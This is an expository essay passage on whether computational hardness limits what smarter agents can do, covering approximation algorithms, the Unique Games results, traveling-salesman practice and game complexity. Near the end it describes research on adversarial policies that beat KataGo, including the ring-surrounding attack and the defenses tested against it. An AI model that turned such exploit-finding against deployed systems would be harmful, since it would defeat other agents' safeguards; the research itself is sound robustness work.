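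The second premise of the hardness argument requires only P ≠ NP, which the October results do not refute. But the argument's defenders usually describe the tasks as *exponentially* hard, as Goetz and Naam did, and that requires an assumption closer to ETH or SH. Gasarch suggests a more cautious assumption, that 3-SAT needs more than 2^(nᶜ) steps for some c between 0 and 1. If c = 1/2, a formula with 2,500 variables might take only 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 13 days at a billion steps per second.

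### Exponential growth at small sizes

Defenders can reply that this is logically true but seldom matters in practice. People who work on scheduling, verification or code-breaking meet exponential growth at only 50 or 100 variables. A plain CDCL solver fails to solve the pigeon formula with 420 variables.

Aaronson argues for taking asymptotic results seriously, though he grants that no finite amount of data could confirm or refute them. Scientists only ever have approximate theories, and he thinks someone who rejects the conclusions of the best available theory should explain why it fails in the case at hand.

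The crossover points also support the defender. A huge constant moved the point where 2ⁿ overtakes n³ only from n = 24 to n = 121. So if the running time of the best method for a task grows as 2ⁿ, or even 1.3ⁿ, the method will become too slow at a few dozen or a few hundred variables, whatever its constants are. The refutation of ETH gives the defender some further support, because it was among the greatest theoretical advances ever made on SAT but did not change the practical limits.

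The reply works best when someone has measured the growth. One can run the best available methods on instances of the task at n = 20, 40, 60 and so on, and see whether the running time keeps doubling with each fixed increase in n. If it does, one can reasonably expect trouble at somewhat larger sizes without relying on an asymptotic theorem.

Such measurements, however, describe a method, not the problem itself. In the 1970s, measurements of exhaustive search would have suggested that 100-variable formulas take trillions of years to solve, yet better methods made them manageable while remaining exponential. To show that no agent could solve the instances that matter, the defender would have to rule out further improvements at the sizes in question, which nobody can do for SAT. The 1.3ⁿ methods would need about 10⁵⁷ steps to guarantee an answer for every 500-variable formula, but no known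 theorem rules out a method that needs only an hour, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule one out either.

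## Exact optimality and good solutions

Many hardness theorems concern finding the best solution, but an agent often needs only a good one. This is a reason to doubt premise 4 of the hardness argument, the claim that an agent can succeed at a task only by solving its hard instances.

In the sliding-tile puzzle, the player puts numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a square tray with one empty space. The familiar version has 15 tiles on a 4-by-4 board. On an n-by-n board, a computer can finish the top row, then the left-hand column, and then treat the rest as a smaller board. In 1995 Ian Parberry described a method of this kind that never needs more than about 5n³ moves, so it solves any solvable 100-by-100 board in at most about five million moves. Finding the shortest solution, however, is NP-hard, as Daniel Ratner and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1986. They also gave a fast method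 whose solutions are never longer than a fixed multiple of the shortest.

Accepting a long solution does not always make a problem easier. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved again. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a Sokoban level has any solution is PSPACE-complete.

### Approximation ratios

Theorists use the approximation ratio to measure how close an algorithm's solutions are to the best possible. When smaller values are better, an algorithm has ratio r if its answer on every instance is at most r times the smallest possible. For example, a tour-finding algorithm with a ratio of 1.5 never returns a tour more than 50 percent longer than the shortest. When larger values are better, the ratio is usually written as a number that is at most 1, so a ratio of 0.9 means the answer is always worth at least 90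 percent of the best.

NP-hard problems differ enormously in the ratios that fast algorithms can reach. Among the easiest to approximate is the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and there are four items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Hundreds of dollars, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $1,190 | 11 |
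| B | 4 kg | $890 | 8 |
| C | 5 kg | $1,010 | 10 |
| D | 5 kg | $1,000 | 10 |

The best choice is A and B, worth $2,080. The approximation method works like this:

1. Round each value down to a whole number of hundreds.
2. Consider the items one at a time. For every rounded total that some set of items reaches, record only the lightest such set. After A and B, the totals are 0, 8, 11 and 19.
3. Discard any set that weighs more than 10 kg. After all four items, the totals are 0, 8, 10, 11, 18, 19 and 20.
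4. Choose the set with the largest total, which is C and D with 20.

C and D are worth $2,010, which is 3.4 percent less than the best choice. The loss had to be under $200, because rounding takes less than $100 off each item's value and the best set has two items.

Finer rounding loses less value but leaves more totals to record. For n items and a permitted error of ε, we can round to multiples of ε/n times the largest value, so the total loss is at most ε times the largest value. The most valuable item fits in the bag by itself, so the best packing is worth at least that much, and the loss is at most a fraction ε of the best packing's value. The method takes about n³/ε steps. For 100 items and an error of one percent, that is 100 million steps, which a computer finishes in under a second, whereas exhaustive search would have 2¹⁰⁰ sets to try. Oscar Ibarra and Chul Kim published a scheme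 of this type in 1975.

The traveling salesman problem is harder to approximate. Most results concern the metric version, in which going straight from one place to another is never longer than going through a third. A simple method finds a tour less than twice as long as the best one. It starts with the shortest network of roads that connects all the places, which is shorter than the best tour because removing one leg of that tour leaves a network that still connects everything. It then walks all the way around the network, using each road twice, and skips places already visited, which never adds distance.

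In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently reduced the ratio to 1.5 by adding some well-chosen extra roads instead of doubling every road. Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recalls that some people thought 1.5 was the best possible ratio and tried to prove it. Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan proved them wrong in 2020 by reducing the ratio by about 10⁻³⁶, and later work increased the reduction to about 10⁻³⁴. Klein told Gasarch that he expects the true limit to be 4/3.

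Progress has been faster on the special case where the distance between two places is the number of links on the shortest route between them through a network. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) reduced the ratio for this case from 1.4 to 89/64, or about 1.39, the first improvement in 14 years.

In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) proved that it is NP-hard to achieve any ratio below 111/110 for the metric travelling salesman problem. Since 111/110 is about 1.009, this result does not rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within one percent of the shortest tour, even if P ≠ NP. For points on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time methods in the 1990s that get as close to the shortest tour as desired. But if distances can be arbitrary, no polynomial-time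 algorithm can guarantee any constant ratio unless P = NP.

The largest clique is very hard to approximate by this measure. An algorithm that names one person guarantees a ratio of n, because the largest clique cannot have more than n members. Work by Johan Håstad and later David Zuckerman showed that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio of n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, so none can guarantee a much better ratio than naming one person does.

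### Traveling salesman tours in practice

Researchers can judge a tour without knowing the shortest one by comparing its length with a lower bound. Every tour uses two links at each place and crosses the boundary around any group of places at least twice. Linear programming can find the minimum total length that meets these conditions when fractions of a link are also allowed. Every tour meets the conditions, so no tour can be shorter than this minimum.

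David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch used bounds of this type in the 1990s to test many methods on large maps of randomly placed points. The table gives rough figures from their experiments, along with the guarantees theorists have proved for the metric problem.

| Method | Guaranteed ratio | Typical excess over the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest unvisited place | no constant | about 25 percent |
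| Christofides and Serdyukov's method | 1.5 | about 10 percent |
| Keep replacing two links with two shorter ones | no constant | about 5 percent |
| Lin–Kernighan, which makes longer chains of replacements | no known constant | about 2 percent |

The method with the best guarantee comes third. An approximation ratio bounds a method's performance on the worst instance, so it is a poor guide to which method to use on an ordinary map.

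Modern programs do much better than 2 percent. Keld Helsgaun used an improved version of Lin–Kernighan to find a tour of 1,904,711 towns and other places around the world, and a lower bound proves that this tour is at most about 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible.

People have also solved very large instances exactly. In 2006 a team that included David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook proved that a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. In 2025 Cook and colleagues did the same for a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. Someone who knew only that the problem is NP-complete would probably not have expected either result.

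Concorde, the program behind these exact solutions, is very slow on some maps. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs sets of points in the plane on which Concorde's running time grows exponentially. But on these maps the lower bound is almost equal to the length of the shortest tour. A driver with a good tour could therefore confirm that it was nearly the best, even though Concorde would take far too long to prove which tour was shortest.

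### Satisficing

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956 for accepting a solution that is good enough instead of seeking the best. A satisficer sets a standard, looks at the options in turn and takes the first that meets it. Simon thought people and other animals generally choose this way because they lack the information and computing power to do better.

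Satisficing can make a search much shorter. If one option in a hundred meets the standard and the options come up at random, a satisficer needs about 100 tries on average, whether there are a million options or 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

But a solution that is better than 99 percent of the options may still be poor. Suppose 1,000 places are scattered at random over a square. A tour that visits them in random order is about 22 times as long as the shortest tour, and most of the best one percent of such tours are still more than 20 times as long. A satisficer who tried tours at random would almost certainly never find a good one. Lin–Kernighan succeeds because it starts from a tour and keeps improving it. Satisficing makes a task easier only when good solutions are common or some method leads toward them.

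For routing, at least, such methods exist, and premise 4 fails. A delivery company doesn't need a proof that its route is the shortest.

### When a good approximation is NP-hard

A defender of the hardness argument can answer that approximation is sometimes NP-hard too. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, note that proofs of such hardness often start from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, completed in 1992.

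Suppose someone offers an assignment as evidence that a formula with a million clauses is satisfiable, but the assignment violates one clause. Anyone who checks ten clauses at random will almost certainly miss the mistake. By the PCP theorem, the evidence can be written in a longer format that makes spot checks reliable, in effect by spreading a single mistake over much of the text. The checker picks a fixed number of bits at random, however long the evidence is, and applies a simple test to them. If the formula is satisfiable, some evidence passes every possible test. If it is not, any supposed evidence fails at least half of them.

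We can treat the bits of the evidence as unknowns and each test as a constraint on a few of them. There are polynomially many tests, so a computer can list them all. Suppose a fast algorithm could always satisfy at least 60 percent as many constraints as the best setting does. It would find a setting that passes at least 60 percent of the tests whenever the formula is satisfiable, while no setting passes more than half if the formula is unsatisfiable. The algorithm would therefore decide SAT, so approximating this problem to within a ratio of 0.6 is NP-hard.

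Theorists know the exact limit for 3-SAT. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of the eight ways to set them, so a random assignment satisfies, on average, 7/8 of the clauses in any formula made of such clauses. For some formulas, no assignment does better. If a formula consists of all eight possible clauses on x, y and z, for example, every assignment satisfies exactly seven.

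Håstad proved in 1997 that, for any ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable formula from one in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses. So if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a noticeably better result than setting the variables by coin flips, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

The limit is weaker if no variable appears in many clauses. *Approximability limits for bounded-degree max-LINSAT and implications for decoded quantum interferometry* (2026) explains that algorithms can provably beat random guessing on such formulas. If each variable appears in at most D clauses, Luca Trevisan's theorem proves hardness only above 7/8 plus an amount proportional to 1/√D, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

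### The Unique Games theorem

For many other problems, the PCP theorem left a wide gap between what algorithms could guarantee and what theorists could prove impossible. One was Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Assigning each point to a group at random puts half the links between the groups on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an algorithm that guarantees about 0.878 of the largest possible number of links.

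Their method gives each point an arrow instead of a group, and chooses the arrows so that those of linked points face in directions as different as possible. This relaxed problem is easy to solve. A random plane through the center then divides the arrows into two groups. If the arrows at the ends of a link are at an angle θ, the link's score in the relaxed problem is (1 − cos θ)/2, and the random plane cuts it with probability θ/180°. This probability is always at least about 0.878 times the score, and the ratio is lowest when θ is about 134°.

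In a ring of five points, each linked to its two neighbors, the best division cuts four of the five links. In the relaxed solution, neighboring arrows are 144° apart, so the plane cuts each link with probability 144/180 = 0.8. The average cut is therefore four links, which is also the maximum, so the method always finds a best cut on this network, even though its general guarantee is only 0.878 of the maximum on average.

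Before October 2026, theorists could prove only that achieving a ratio above 16/17, or about 0.941, was NP-hard. Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002 to explain why nobody could close such gaps. In a unique game, a player gives each point of a network a number from 1 to k. Each link has a rule that determines the number at one end from the number at the other. For example, the number at one end might have to be three higher than the number at the other, wrapping around to 1 after k.

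If all the rules can be obeyed at once, the game is easy. The player picks a number for one point and follows the links to find all the others, trying at most k starting numbers. This method fails when a few rules conflict with the rest, because an error at one link changes every number after it. Khot conjectured that for a large enough k it is NP-hard to tell a game in which a player can obey 99 percent of the rules from one in which no player can obey more than 1 percent, and that the same is true however close these figures are to 100 and 0.

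OpenAI released its system's proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a computer-checked version. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the proof implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to get even a slightly better approximation than the standard method provides. The best known of these problems is Max-Cut. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell had shown that 0.878 is the best possible approximation ratio for Max-Cut if the conjecture is true, and Prasad Raghavendra had extended this result to every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many simple constraints as possible. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the release also included proofs that do not rely on the conjecture for Max-Cut and several other problems.

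One of these is vertex cover, which asks for the fewest points that touch every link in a network. A simple method repeatedly finds a link that no chosen point touches and adds both of its endpoints. Any solution must include at least one of the two, so the method never uses more than twice the minimum. OpenAI's system proved that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below two is NP-hard.

While OpenAI prepared its release, human theorists were working on a related conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer heard rumors of the AI proof in September and hurried to publish a result with two colleagues. In that paper, Fei, Minzer and Wang consider networks whose points can be colored with three colors so that linked points always differ. They proved that finding such a coloring is NP-hard even when any fixed number of colors, such as a thousand,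 is allowed.

Even a rough approximation can be hard to guarantee. Suppose a university must assign exams to time slots so that no student has two exams at once. This is a graph coloring problem in which exams are points, shared students are links, and slots are colors. Even if three slots are enough, no fast algorithm can guarantee a timetable with at most a thousand, unless P = NP. But this theorem is about what happens as the number of exams grows. For n exams, the best known algorithm uses somewhat fewer than n^0.2 colors, ignoring constant and minor factors, and n^0.2 does not reach 1,000 until there are 10¹⁵ exams.

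The table gives the position in early December 2026, assuming P ≠ NP.

| Problem | What fast algorithms can guarantee | What they cannot guarantee | Limit proved before October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | any ratio below 1 | the exact best | the same |
| Metric traveling salesman | just under 1.5 | below 111/110 | the same |
| Vertex cover | 2 | below 2 | below √2, or about 1.41 |
| Satisfying 3-SAT clauses | 7/8 | above 7/8 | the same |
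| Max-Cut | about 0.878 | above about 0.878 | above 16/17 |
| Coloring a three-colorable network | just under n^0.2 colors | any fixed number of colors | 5 colors |
| Largest clique | little better than a ratio of n | n^(1−ε) | the same |

Algorithms can do somewhat better than the 0.878 limit for Max-Cut on simpler networks, where each point has at most d links. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that improves on 0.878 by roughly 1/d, which is a real gain when d is small, and proves that a much larger improvement is NP-hard.

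The October release also includes an algorithm that approximates edit distance in almost linear time, while known exact methods take about n² steps.

### Approximation in models of the mind

Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about people. Many of their models describe the mind as solving an NP-hard problem. For example, a model might hold that people settle on the most probable explanation of what they observe, as a doctor might look for the most probable combination of illnesses behind a set of symptoms. People often explain what they observe within seconds, so defenders of such models tend to answer that the brain approximates the best solution or satisfices, meaning that it accepts one that is good enough.

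Van Rooij (2018), in *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity*, objects that this often fails to make the model workable. Her main evidence comes from Johan Kwisthout, who proved that finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is NP-hard. Finding one whose probability is at least q is also NP-hard, for any q between 0 and 1, so satisficing with q as the standard is no easier in general.

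An approximation could instead be an explanation that resembles the most probable one. An explanation can be almost as probable without resembling it. Suppose the most probable explanation, at 30 percent, is that a patient has flu but no cold or allergy. Another, at 29 percent, is that the patient has a cold and an allergy but no flu. The two disagree about every illness. Kwisthout proved that finding an explanation that resembles the most probable one is also NP-hard.

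Van Rooij also rejects the reply that people use rules of thumb, because if the rules give different answers from the model, the model is wrong about what people compute. She recommends looking for the features of a problem that make it hard. An algorithm may take exponential time in some quantity k, such as the number of possible causes, but only polynomial time in the overall size n. Researchers can then check whether k is small in everyday life and whether people's performance in the laboratory breaks down when k is large.

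This is a good objection to saying only that "the brain approximates", but it gives much less support to the hardness argument. People explain what they see well enough to get by, so either k is small in the situations they meet or their explanations are worse than the model implies. A machine could exploit the same small k, and might cope with a somewhat larger one.

### Ratios and what agents value

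Limits on approximation are also worst-case results. Goemans and Williamson reported that the cuts in their own trials were usually within about 4 percent of the best, while the guarantee allows a gap of 12 percent. The Unique Games theorem ruled out a better guarantee for the worst network, but it did not make the cuts in those trials worse.

A ratio may also fail to measure what an agent cares about. The agent might want to leave as few links uncut as possible, rather than cut as many as possible. The best division is the same for both goals. But suppose a network has 1,000 links and the best division cuts 990. An algorithm that guarantees a ratio of 0.878 could cut only 870, which is 88 percent as many as the best division cuts, but leaves 130 uncut instead of 10, or 13 times as many. OpenAI's system proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant ratio for minimizing uncut links,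 a problem known as Min-UnCut, unless P = NP.

To use such a theorem, the defender therefore has to say which measure matches the agent's interests. A spy agency that wants to separate two groups of contacts might care about every remaining link, while a company dividing its staff between two offices might be happy with 870 out of 990.

A small shortfall from the optimum is sometimes expensive, as it would be for Gwern's shipping company, which has a thin profit margin and needs routes that are close to the best. Routing programs already provide such routes. In a contest, an agent usually has to do better than its rival, which may be far from optimal.

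Good approximations help the defender in one respect. If a tour is already within 0.05 percent of the shortest, more intelligence can shorten it by at most 0.05 percent. Premise 5, that more intelligence helps little, is then nearly true for routing on a given map, but this is because existing methods are almost perfect. For a task like exam scheduling, current methods may leave much more room for improvement on some instances. Hardness theorems rule out a fast method that always closes the gap, but they do not establish how much of it a better agent could close on the timetables that universities need.

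## Perfect play and beating an opponent

Board games are a good test of how well an agent can compete without playing perfectly. Theorists have proved strong hardness results about them, and people have played against programs for decades, so we can compare the theorems with the outcomes of actual games.

### What theorists have proved about games

These theorems all concern the problem of deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position on an n-by-n board, however well the opponent plays. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that this problem is PSPACE-complete for Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides of the board. Shigeki Iwata and Takumi Kasai proved the same for Othello in 1994. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for chess, and J. M. Robson proved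 the same for checkers in 1984.

The difference comes from how long a game can last. Every move in Othello or Hex fills a cell, so a game on an n×n board ends within n² moves, and a polynomial amount of memory is enough to work out who wins. In chess and checkers the pieces can move back and forth, so a forced win may take exponentially many moves. The chess proof leaves out the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If a similar rule applies and its limit grows only polynomially with the size of the board, the problem is in PSPACE.

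Since P ≠ EXPTIME, no program can determine the winner from every position of n-by-n chess or checkers in polynomial time. Yet chess was one of the first games at which machines beat people, when it should have been one of the last if such theorems limited playing strength.

The theorems are about positions in general, which can be much harder than the starting position. John Nash showed in the late 1940s that the first player can always win from an empty Hex board of any size. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts the player who has it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy too, so both would win, which is impossible. Determining who can win from an empty board therefore takes no computation, but Nash's proof doesn't provide a winning strategy.

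### From a formula to a position

The PSPACE proofs translate the formula game between Ann and Ben into a board position. A useful halfway stage is a game in which the two take turns moving a single token along one-way roads between towns. The token may not visit a town twice, and a player who cannot move loses. For the earlier formula, in which Ann sets x and z and Ben sets y, the map works like this:

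1. The token passes through three forks, one for each variable. One branch of each fork goes through a town called "true" and the other through a town called "false", and then the branches rejoin. Extra towns along the way ensure that the right player chooses at each fork.
2. After the last fork, Ben moves the token to a town that stands for one of the four clauses. He wants a clause that is false.
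3. Ann moves it on to a town for one of the three parts of that clause. She wants a part that is true.
4. The only road from there leads back to the matching town at the fork. If the part is true, the token has already been there, so Ben is stuck and loses. If it is false, Ben can make the move, but the next town is the one where the branches rejoin. The token has been there already, so Ann loses.

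If all three variables are true and Ben picks the clause "not x or not y or z", Ann picks z. Ben then can't move, because the token has already visited the "true" town for z. Ann can force a win on the map exactly when she can force one in the formula game.

The last step of the proof is to build the roads out of the pieces of a real game, which David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser did for Go in 1980. In their positions, Black has almost surrounded a huge white group, which can escape only along narrow corridors between walls of stones. These corridors are the roads, and so much depends on the white group that either player would lose by moving elsewhere.

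Such theorems do not show that machines can't play a game well, for three reasons. The theorems do not apply to real boards, which have a fixed size. Positions like Lichtenstein and Sipser's, with their mazes of corridors, do not come up when people play. And the theorems are about who wins under perfect play, whereas a player in a real game only has to beat the opponent.

### Solved games

To solve a game is to work out its result under perfect play. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, distinguishes three levels. At the weakest level, we know who wins but not how, as with Nash's result for Hex. In a weakly solved game, we also know a practical strategy that achieves the result from the starting position. In a strongly solved game, we know the result of every position that can arise.

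Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers in 2007, after 18 years of work, proving that the game is a draw with perfect play by both sides. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but their proof needed only about 10¹⁴ of them.

Othello on the standard 8-by-8 board is much larger, with roughly 10²⁸ positions and 10⁵⁸ possible games. Takizawa proved that it is also a draw. He listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images and rotations as one, and used a strong program, Edax, to estimate the result of each. He then chose 2,587 of them that would together prove the draw if their estimates were correct. To confirm those estimates, he used Edax to solve about 1.5 billion later positions, which required searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. At the speed he reports, that search would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years.

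The search covered at most about one in six billion of the possible positions. It could skip the rest because a proof that Black can at least draw needs only one good move at each of Black's turns, but must cover every reply by White. With ten choices at each of 58 turns, there are 10⁵⁸ possible games, but the proof has to cover only 10²⁹ of them because it considers all ten choices only at White's 29 turns. A second proof must show that White can also at least draw. Many of these games pass through the same positions, which reduces the work much further.

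Proving a result still takes far more effort than playing well. Takizawa spent much of the computation on positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. A player can usually trust that judgment, but someone proving the result has to verify it.

Perfect play doesn't always beat a weak opponent, either. Takizawa's program never loses from the starting position, but he does not guarantee that it will take advantage of a blunder. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) addresses this problem in another game that is a draw under perfect play. All moves that keep the draw are equally perfect, so the program described there uses a rule of thumb to pick the ones that make the draw hard for the opponent to hold. Suppose that after one move nine of the opponent's ten replies keep the draw, and after another only one does. Against someone who replies at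 random, the first move wins 10 percent of the time and the second 90 percent.

### Programs against people

Programs overtook the best people at these games well before anyone solved them, and chess and Go are still unsolved.

| Game | Hardness on n-by-n boards | Perfect play on the standard board | Programs reach the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | EXPTIME-complete | draw, proved in 2007 | 1994 |
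| Othello | PSPACE-complete | draw, proved in 2023 | 1997 |
| Chess | EXPTIME-complete | unknown | 1997 |
| Go | at least PSPACE-hard | unknown | 2016 |

In 1997 the Othello program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games of a match. Two years before Takizawa's proof, *OLIVAW* (2021) reported that the best Othello programs systematically beat people. The programs looked up their first moves in large databases, examined hundreds of millions of positions for each midgame move, and played perfectly only for the last 20 to 30 moves.

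In chess, the gap between the best program and Carlsen has grown since the 2016 comparison that Gwern used, in which the program was 476 points above Carlsen's peak. In 2025 the leading program, Stockfish, was rated roughly 3,600 on a list that volunteers compile from games between programs, and Carlsen was rated about 2,840. A difference of 760 points gives the program an expected score of about 0.99 per game. This figure is rough, because Stockfish earned its rating against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people, but it is consistent with the results of matches between programs and people. In 2005 Hydra beat Michael Adams, then one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ to ½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2.

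Go players can measure the gap with a handicap, which gives the weaker side extra stones at the start. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a two-stone handicap. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), the handicap was worth about 18.5 points and gave Shin an estimated 99 percent chance of winning at the start of a game. He still lost the first game heavily, but he won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, which surprised experts who had thought one win would be a success.

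The conditions also favored Shin. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, a Guangzhou newspaper, 2026) reports that he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. He tried to keep his lead by avoiding complicated fights. Three games are too few to determine the size of the gap. Even if KataGo won 75 percent of such games in the long run, Shin would win a three-game match about one time in six. Still, the match suggests that the best human is only about two stones weaker than KataGo at 20 seconds per move, though that is a very large difference in even games.

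A game's complexity class is a poor guide to how far the best human players are from perfect play. Checkers and chess are both EXPTIME-complete, yet the best checkers player, Marion Tinsley, seems to have been close to perfect. He beat the program Chinook in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In their 1994 rematch they drew all six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness, and Chinook took the title. A better program could hardly have done more against him, because checkers is a draw under perfect play and nobody can beat a player who plays it perfectly. The best human chess players turned out to be much further from perfect play.

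### Looking one move further ahead

A small example shows how a player can win without knowing who ought to win. Six coins lie in a row, and two players take turns removing a coin from either end. The player whose coins are worth more at the end wins. The row is

> 5, 20, 1, 1, 3, 4

Carl looks one move ahead and takes the more valuable end coin. Dana looks two moves ahead. For each end coin, she subtracts the value of the best coin Carl could take next from the value of her own, and picks the coin with the higher result. Neither looks far enough ahead to see how a six-move game will end.

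If Carl starts, he takes the 5, which exposes the 20, and Dana takes it. Carl then takes the 4, Dana takes the 3, and each gets a 1, so Dana wins 24 to 10. If Dana starts, she sees that taking the 5 would give Carl the 20, so she takes the 4. Carl takes the 5, Dana takes the 20, Carl takes the 3, and each gets a 1, so Dana wins 25 to 9.

We can work out by hand that the first player wins 25 to 9 with perfect play. So when Carl went first, he started in a winning position, but he lost it on his first move. Dana won that game because she saw one move further ahead than he did.

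Each additional move that a chess program looks ahead takes several times more work than the last but brings a similar advantage. A typical position has about 35 legal moves. With the pruning that programs use, each additional move, by either side, multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35. A thousand times as much computing power therefore adds only about four moves. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson had versions of his chess program Belle play one another at different depths and found that each additional move was worth roughly 200 rating points. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76 per game.

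This weakens the defender's argument that large differences in computing power matter little when search time grows exponentially. In chess, a thousandfold increase lets a program search only a few moves deeper, as the argument implies, but that is enough to win most games. Each extra move helps less as programs search deeper. The best programs nearly always draw against each other from the normal starting position, so they may have little room left to improve, though that limit is far above the best human players.

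### Attacks on Go programs

The best evidence that these programs can be beaten comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a second program, the adversary, trained only to beat KataGo. The researchers could not see KataGo's internal settings, but they could check what it would do in any position. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

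Visits measure how much KataGo searches per move, and 64 are enough for it to play at a superhuman level. At 4,096 visits, it lost 97.3 percent of its games to the adversary, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. Wang and colleagues found that the attack could succeed even at ten million visits. One of them also learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* therefore wrongly describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo.

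The adversary is otherwise a weak player, and amateurs beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. A rating can't represent this cycle, because it puts all players in a single order.

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defense and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program. The second defense was nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other, and the third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table shows how often the ring attack worked. The figure for the December 2023 version at the larger search comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group.

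| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 version, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 version, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 version, trained on examples | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 version, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

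The rows involve different adversaries, so the higher figure for May 2024 doesn't mean that the defense got worse. The defenses made attacks harder and more computationally demanding but did not stop them. KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, but then lost to a new variation that a person would find hardly any more difficult. Another adversary found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, after using 6 percent as much computation as KataGo's training.

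Tseng and colleagues think a faster way to find attacks might make a thorough defense practical. Training KataGo against any one known attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

Defenders of the hardness argument have already pointed out that a rival can look for an agent's worst cases, and these results support them. Here the search was feasible, and KataGo had to play the resulting positions. To be safe against every opponent, a program must never throw away a draw or a win in any position that an opponent can reach. In a game that is a draw under perfect play, this requires at least a weak solution, which Takizawa's program has for Othello but no program has for chess or full-sized Go. So the difficulty of perfect play limits how sure we can be that a program will never lose, even if it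 beats every human champion.

But amateurs can easily learn to see the danger in rings, so computational hardness does not explain KataGo's trouble with them. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. KataGo learned mainly by playing against copies of itself, which share its blind spots and so never exploit them.

### From board games to other conflicts

A complexity-theory student who posts as lazygraduatestudent raised a different objection in an online discussion of Gwern's essay. The student thinks there is almost certainly no good method for working out who wins from a random Go position, and by how much. The student would not be surprised if a quantum computer built from the whole galaxy failed to settle one such position before the end of the universe. This claim is plausible but unproven. The student adds that an AI might not need to solve Go, because "consistently crushing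 humans at it" could be enough, and humans can't solve the hard positions either.

Gwern was not satisfied with this answer. Neither people nor machines can solve Go or chess, but machines nearly always beat people at both. These results rule out a skeptic's argument that people and machines are equally powerful at these games because no one can solve the hard positions.

It is less clear how far the lesson extends beyond board games. A board game has exact rules, an undisputed winner and a fast simulator, so a program can practice against itself millions of times. Nobody can replay a war or an election like that. The student suspects that no AI could accurately predict how the world will respond to its political maneuvers.

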